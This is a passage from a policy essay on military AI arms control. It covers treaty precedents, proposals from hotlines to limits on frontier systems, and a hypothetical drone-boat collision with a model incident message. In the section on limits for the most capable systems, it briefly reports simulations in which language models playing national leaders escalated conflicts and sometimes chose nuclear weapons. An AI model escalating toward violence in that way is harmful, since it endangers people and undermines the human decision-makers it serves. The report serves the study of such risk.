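Supporters of a separate treaty can reply that the major powers are not accepting limits in the CCW either. This is a good reply to the complaint that the treaty would leave out the main users, but a weaker one to the complaint that it could hurt its members. A country that gives up autonomous drones while a hostile neighbour keeps them may be worse off than with no treaty. As in the earlier example of five negotiating states, much depends on whether middle powers would join without the strongest states.

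### How far do mines resemble autonomous weapons?

A landmine is arguably a primitive autonomous weapon. A soldier buries it and leaves, and it later explodes under whoever steps on it, without anyone having chosen that person as a target. Campaigners object to autonomous weapons for much the same reason.

People came to hate landmines mainly because of their victims. Doctors had treated thousands of civilians who lost legs years after a war had ended, and the mines could not distinguish a soldier from a child. An autonomous drone may be able to. Outsiders can also seldom tell when a drone has acted on its own, so campaigners would find it harder to show which deaths autonomy caused.

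The cluster munitions treaty sets an awkward precedent for rules on military AI. It exempts weapons that carry fewer than ten submunitions, provided that each submunition weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and attack a single target, and destroys or disables itself if it fails to go off. The exemption covers Germany's SMArt 155 artillery shell, which releases two submunitions that search the ground with their own sensors and fire at a vehicle without human approval. Governments kept this weapon partly because it found its own targets and so endangered fewer civilians.

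Autonomy is also becoming more useful to militaries, unlike anti-personnel mines. By 1997 many officers in rich countries thought they could replace mines with other weapons, though South Korea and Finland disagreed.

The two earlier treaties suggest that a weapons ban works better when states that make or use the weapon join it. The landmine ban worked as well as it did because it included dozens of countries that had made or used mines, among them Britain, France and Italy. No state with nuclear weapons has joined the nuclear ban, and none has disarmed because of it. A treaty on autonomous weapons with only Austria, Mexico, New Zealand and similar states would be closer to the nuclear ban. If Germany, France, South Korea and Türkiye joined, it would affect weapons production and exports. France and Germany have so far offered to negotiate only within the CCW, and Türkiye opposes a binding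 text.

A narrower treaty would follow the landmine model more closely. The 1997 treaty did not cover anti-vehicle mines, and a group of states could ban only autonomous weapons that target people, while allowing those that attack tanks, ships or missiles. The International Committee of the Red Cross has recommended such a prohibition since 2021. A member could accept it more easily than a ban on all autonomous weapons, and its humanitarian purpose would be clearer. Yet drones in Ukraine attack individual soldiers every day, so even this ban would require front-line states to give up weapons they expect to need.

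## Which agreements on military AI are within reach?

Current proposals for military AI agreements range from a telephone hotline to limits on the most powerful systems. The table compares six of them on four obstacles: the military advantage each side would give up, whether other states could detect a breach, how many states would have to join, and how easily a government could block or suspend the agreement to gain leverage in another dispute. The ratings are the author's judgement, and the table gives the main reason for each.

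| Proposal | Advantage given up | Could others see a breach? | States needed | Hostage risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed commitment on human control of nuclear use | Low: leaders want to keep this decision anyway, though details could expose weak warning systems | Rarely: outsiders cannot watch a leader decide | Two to start, nine for full coverage | High: Taiwan and Ukraine have already stalled nuclear talks |
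| Incident hotline with alert thresholds | Very low: each side shares a few facts | Partly: silence is obvious, but a lie is not | Two | Medium: China has cut contact to show displeasure |
| Rules for encounters between uncrewed systems | Low: they restrict harassment, not weapons | Usually: both sides' sensors record the encounter | Two, preferably with the region's other navies | Medium: the two sides dispute who may sail where |
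| Shared testing and legal review standards | Low to medium: tests take time and reveal flaws | Partly: outsiders can read the procedures but not watch an army follow them | A few allies to start | Low among allies, medium among rivals |
| Ban on autonomous weapons that target people | High for armies at war, low for most others | Rarely: a strike looks the same either way | Many, including some that make or use drones | High under a consensus rule, low in a separate treaty |
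| Limits on the most capable military AI | Very high: the systems might decide a war | Rarely: inspectors can find data centres but not see what an army does with a model | The United States and China, then others as they catch up | High: chips and trade affect the same systems |

The hotline and the encounter rules look easiest to agree on because they require little of either side, two governments can start them, and neither depends on inspecting software.

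### What each proposal would require

Three analysts at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, want Trump and Xi to bring other nuclear powers into the 2024 promise on human control. In Breaking Defense's *To compete with China on military AI, US should set the standards*, they also suggest that the two leaders ask officials to work out how to carry out and verify the promise. Adding countries would be easier than agreeing on those details, since Britain and France have already made similar statements. Israel could hardly sign, however, because it has never acknowledged having nuclear weapons.

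A detailed version might require two independent kinds of sensor to confirm an attack before software could recommend a response. Kimball also wants independent audits. Auditors would learn how a country detects an attack and when its sensors fail, so China, with its smaller arsenal, would have the most reason to refuse audits.

Rules for encounters could build on agreements that navies already use. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) proposes extending the American and Chinese understandings on safe conduct at sea and in the air to uncrewed craft. These craft would get standard signals, including one for being out of control, and armed craft might be barred from some areas. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief, adds in Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* that a person should have to authorise any use of weapons in peacetime encounters.

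Existing rules on incidents at sea don't clearly cover uncrewed craft. In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel in front of an American drone over the Black Sea and then struck it. According to War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident* (2024), this would have violated the Incidents at Sea Agreement if the drone had carried a crew. Global ECCO's *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems* explains that lawyers also disagree about whether an uncrewed craft is a "vessel" with a vessel's rights of navigation. Two navies could avoid that dispute by applying their rules to all uncrewed craft, whatever their legal status.

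China may still object, because safer encounters would make it easier for American forces to operate near its coast. It has said that "crisis prevention should take precedence over crisis management", which Kühn and Williams read as a complaint about American patrols there. Rules also fail when a government wants a confrontation. CNAS notes that Chinese warships have made risky approaches to American ones despite an agreement not to. But an agreement that fails to prevent a clash can still limit the damage. When Indian and Chinese soldiers fought on their border in 2020, they used fists and clubs, partly because earlier agreements had discouraged them from carrying guns there.

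America's allies are the obvious first partners for shared testing standards, since they want weapons that work with American ones. They could agree on how to test a system against jamming, or what a lawyer must know before approving it. Mishra, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Code, Command, and Conflict*, found similar principles, such as reliability and traceability, in the American, British and Indian policies, but only more general ones in China's. They expect even the similar principles to lead to quite different practices. Kahl suggests exchanging testing principles and documents with China, but not code. That would reveal less, but leave each side unsure whether the other's weapons had passed.

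A ban on autonomous weapons that target people has a clear moral purpose. Guterres calls such targeting "a moral line that must not be crossed", as Blanchard recounts in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*. The boundary is less clear on a battlefield, because a drone that attacks trucks will usually kill the drivers. Negotiators would have to decide whether such a drone targets people or vehicles. A broad ban would greatly restrict front-line armies, while a narrow one might let them keep killing the same people by targeting their vehicles.

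Limits on the most capable systems could cap the computing power used for military models or keep the strongest models out of weapons and cyberattacks. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the United States and China to discuss pacing advanced AI in general. One military reason to do so is that models may escalate conflicts. In an experiment cited by Fujimoto and Benz, five language models played national leaders in a simulated world. All five escalated conflicts, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violence or nuclear weapons. Those models are now old, but a later study of 12 newer ones found similar dangers.

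Political support is much weaker. Trump said on 19 November, the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Fujimoto and Benz themselves think the time for AI arms control may not have come, and point to confidence-building measures as an alternative.

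### A drone collision in the South China Sea

Suppose four armed American uncrewed boats are patrolling near a disputed reef when one loses its satellite link. Its software follows a stored route, and the boat hits an uncrewed Chinese patrol boat. The other three are heading for a Chinese frigate eight kilometres away at 37 kilometres an hour and will reach it in 13 minutes. The frigate's captain has to decide whether the collision was an accident or the start of an attack.

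Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, describes a similar malfunction, after which American officers would want to tell China that the drone's actions were unintended. The two governments announced their channel for AI incidents in nearly identical words, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). However, they have not published what would trigger a message.

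Three thresholds would suit a case like this:

- an uncrewed military craft hits something belonging to the other side;
- an armed craft stays out of its operator's control for more than two minutes within 20 kilometres of the other side's forces;
- a craft fires without an order.

The second threshold could have produced a warning before the collision, but commanders would dislike sending one because China would learn from it that the link is down, that its jamming may have worked, and that the boat is easy to seize. In December 2016 a Chinese naval crew picked up an American underwater drone off the Philippines and kept it for five days. A very sensitive threshold would also produce too many alerts. If 500 craft each crossed it once a month, the duty officers would receive about 17 messages a day and might stop taking them seriously.

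The first message should contain only what the frigate needs and what the Americans actually know:

| Part of the message | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | An agreed code and a message number | Shows that it is genuine |
| Event | Collision at 02:10, with coordinates | Avoids an argument over whose waters these are |
| Condition of the boat | Armed, not responding, last seen heading north | Tells the frigate what to avoid |
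| Other boats | All three will stop by 02:17 and then turn south | Gives the frigate something to check on radar |
| Request | Stay two kilometres from the damaged boat | Reduces the risk of a second accident |
| Next message | 02:25 | Shows when a delay should cause concern |

The first message after an incident should leave out the cause, because nobody will know it yet and a wrong explanation would make later messages less believable. It should also leave out blame. After a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided near Hainan in 2001, China held the American crew for 11 days while the two governments argued over the wording of a letter of regret.

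In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh report that the telephone link between the two countries' defence ministries requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call. They propose a separate AI channel between civilian agencies, such as the State Department and China's foreign ministry, supported by technical experts. Governments often cut military contacts first in a dispute, so a civilian channel makes sense for a stolen AI model or a system out of control on the internet. It is poorly suited to a collision at sea, because a diplomat in Beijing cannot order a frigate's captain to hold fire. Elmgren and Koh also reserve the channel for incidents that need an urgent, large-scale response, and a collision that only damages two boats might not qualify.

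Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, suggest adapting the existing defence channels for incidents in the physical world. The best people to answer a call about this collision would be duty officers at the American Indo-Pacific Command in Hawaii and China's Southern Theatre Command, who can reach their ships within minutes. The governments have an opportunity to arrange this because in September they also agreed to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

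If nobody in Beijing answers a call, American officers cannot tell whether China is preparing to fire or its duty officer is waiting for permission to speak. Elmgren and Koh report that calls to Beijing went unanswered after the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and again after the Hainan collision. A written message with an automatic receipt would help, because China could read it without appearing to agree to a conversation with the United States. The Americans could also call the frigate directly by marine radio and turn their boats away at once, so that the frigate's crew would see them turn even though the call to Beijing had failed.

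Kahl proposes agreed procedures for checking text and voices, in case somebody uses AI to fake a call. These procedures can prove who sent a message but not that it is true. They will not be enough if China thinks the message is a trick, because a government that had deliberately rammed the boat would also call it an accident.

Suppose Chinese officers think an accident and an attack equally likely. The Americans would certainly report an accident, and would send the same message after 80% of deliberate attacks. After reading it, the officers should put the chance of an accident at

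0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 56%,

which is hardly more than before. Now suppose the other boats also stop and turn south, which an attacker would let them do only 10% of the time. The chance of an accident rises to

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 91%.

These invented figures show why the most useful line in the message is the one the frigate can check. Naval officers could later compare their logs at a regular meeting. If all five "malfunctions" the United States reported in a year had pushed Chinese boats off the same reef, China would be right to stop believing the reports.

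### Do small steps help or get in the way?

Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler of CNAS argue in *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) that the two armed forces should discuss incidents like this collision before one happens. They say regular exchanges would help each side tell accidents from intended attacks, and could later lead to shared standards. In *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (2026), Kelly, Mishra and Murphy also argue that the two governments should get used to talking before a crisis.

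The Cold War gives this view some support. The United States and the Soviet Union used their hotline in real crises, and their navies met every year even when relations were terrible. The record between the United States and China is less encouraging. The two countries have had a leaders' hotline since 1998 and a defence link since 2008, but China has repeatedly left both unused when they were most needed. The defence link did help in 2020, when, according to Ruhl, the top American general used it to reassure his Chinese counterpart that no surprise attack was coming, though one successful call does not establish regular use. CNAS also warned in a 2024 study that negotiating such measures can use up trust.

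Treaty campaigners worry that small steps let governments look responsible while refusing binding law. Blanchard, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, reports that some policymakers think efforts that are too modest could prevent meaningful regulation later. In November, Beatrice Fihn of Lex International made a related complaint about delay. The states that rejected a weak protocol on cluster munitions in 2011 had the same fear.

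Defenders of small steps reply that a hotline does not stop anyone from negotiating a treaty. Sun Chenghao, a Chinese scholar who contributed to Sisson's paper, wants confidence-building measures now, agreed "red lines" for military AI, and eventually binding law. Blanchard objects to treating the choice as all-or-nothing and notes that some governments see non-binding texts as a foundation for later law.

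The evidence is mixed on whether small steps give governments cover to resist stronger rules. The United States promoted its own voluntary declaration in 2023 while opposing a treaty. But it had already opposed a treaty for years, and in 2026 it declined to endorse even the voluntary REAIM text, which a government that needed cover would have signed. The weak rules on landmines adopted in 1996 did not end the campaign for a ban either, and may have helped it by prompting Canada to start separate talks outside the CCW. The risk is greater when a weak text covers the same weapons as the stronger one campaigners want, as the CCW's next instrument might. Few governments could present a rule about how drone boats signal to each other as a substitute for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

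*AI Dialogue with China*, from the free-market Washington think tank R Street, argues that the United States should not sign any enforceable agreement, though it accepts hotlines, voluntary norms and continuous talks. R Street fears that talks will gradually lead to constraints that weaken whichever side honours them. Its examples are Japan, which left the naval treaties after its rivals had planned their fleets around them, and the Soviet Union, which built a huge biological weapons programme after signing a ban.

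Both examples show that states cheat on treaties or leave them, but neither clearly shows that a treaty weakened the side that complied. Tight budgets also held back the American fleet, since Congress did not authorise a navy as large as the treaties allowed until 1934. The naval limits had also restrained Japan, which had the smaller economy. The United States had given up its biological weapons before the ban existed. R Street's argument is stronger for AI, where a secret lead might grow quickly and a rival might not notice it in time.

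Voluntary rules can also disadvantage a state that follows them. An army that tests its drones for another year may face one that does not, and a ship that always gives way invites harassment. Stokes and Remler concede that China's record under a 2015 agreement on cyberattacks calls for vigilance, but reply that the United States already has a policy on military AI and can promote responsible behaviour without limiting its capabilities. Expert players in an exercise by CNAS and Stanford's Hoover Institution also concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for drones even if China refused or broke them, according to Breaking Defense. This is only expert opinion, but the reasoning is sound, since a navy that makes its own boats predictable has fewer accidents whatever its rival does.

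The three camps disagree less about hotlines than their language suggests. R Street would accept the collision channel, and treaty campaigners have little reason to oppose it, but the camps disagree about what should follow. If the channel works for several years and both governments still refuse every limit, campaigners will have better evidence that small steps don't lead to larger ones, though the channel will still have been worth having if it stopped even one frigate from firing.

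### Design choices and their costs

**Narrow scope** leaves governments with less to disagree about. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want the AI talks to exchange technical practices and leave out export controls. But chips are what China most wants from the United States, so excluding them removes the strongest incentive for a Chinese concession. A narrow agenda suits agreements that both sides already want. Narrow limits can also shift competition to whatever they leave out, as the limits on battleships encouraged navies to build cruisers.

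**A separate forum** can keep meeting when other talks collapse. Godek and Elmgren would model theirs partly on the regular maritime safety talks between the American and Chinese militaries, with separate groups for technical, industry and military questions. But a specialised forum may lack the authority to settle anything. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that no single American institution is clearly responsible for AI risk diplomacy and that China has a similar problem. A government could also boycott the forum over Taiwan.

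**Reciprocal steps** avoid a long negotiation. One side announces a limited act of restraint and continues it if the other responds. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced the withdrawal of most American short-range nuclear weapons from foreign bases and ships, and Gorbachev replied with similar steps eight days later. Kühn and Williams propose this method for the United States and China. Each navy could, for example, begin by keeping armed drone boats a fixed distance from the other's crewed ships. The 1991 promises did not provide for inspections, and American officials later complained that Russia had not fully carried them out. Another leader can also cancel such steps as quickly as they were announced.

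**Expiry and review clauses** make it less risky to sign rules for a technology that nobody can predict. A government might accept a limit for three years that it would refuse for thirty, and reviews would let experts update definitions. But each renewal gives a state another chance to demand concessions by threatening to let the agreement lapse. A fixed final date creates a further problem. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, states hold back only because they value later rounds. The last round has none after it, so both states will cheat then. Both can foresee this, so neither has a reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Real governments are seldom so calculating, but an agreement that they can renew repeatedly is safer than one with a fixed end, such as New START, which had run out of extensions by 2026.

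**Entry into force only when rivals join** addresses R Street's main worry, because no state has to hold back alone. India could sign a ban knowing that it would bind India only once Pakistan and China had joined. The drawback is that each named state gets a veto, much as under a consensus rule. If a treaty needs five particular states and each has an independent 80% chance of joining, the chance that all five join is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The 1996 ban on all nuclear tests is still not in force because several of the 44 named states that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so.

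A release clause is more flexible. The treaty takes effect at once for willing states, but they may exceed its limits if an outsider does. Britain, France and the United States used such a clause in the 1936 naval treaty to raise their battleship limit from 35,000 to 45,000 tons in 1938, after Japan refused to say whether it was building oversized ships. The clause kept them from being held to a limit that Japan didn't observe, but to use it they first had to suspect what Japan was building. That might be harder with targeting software, because there may be no shipyard to watch.
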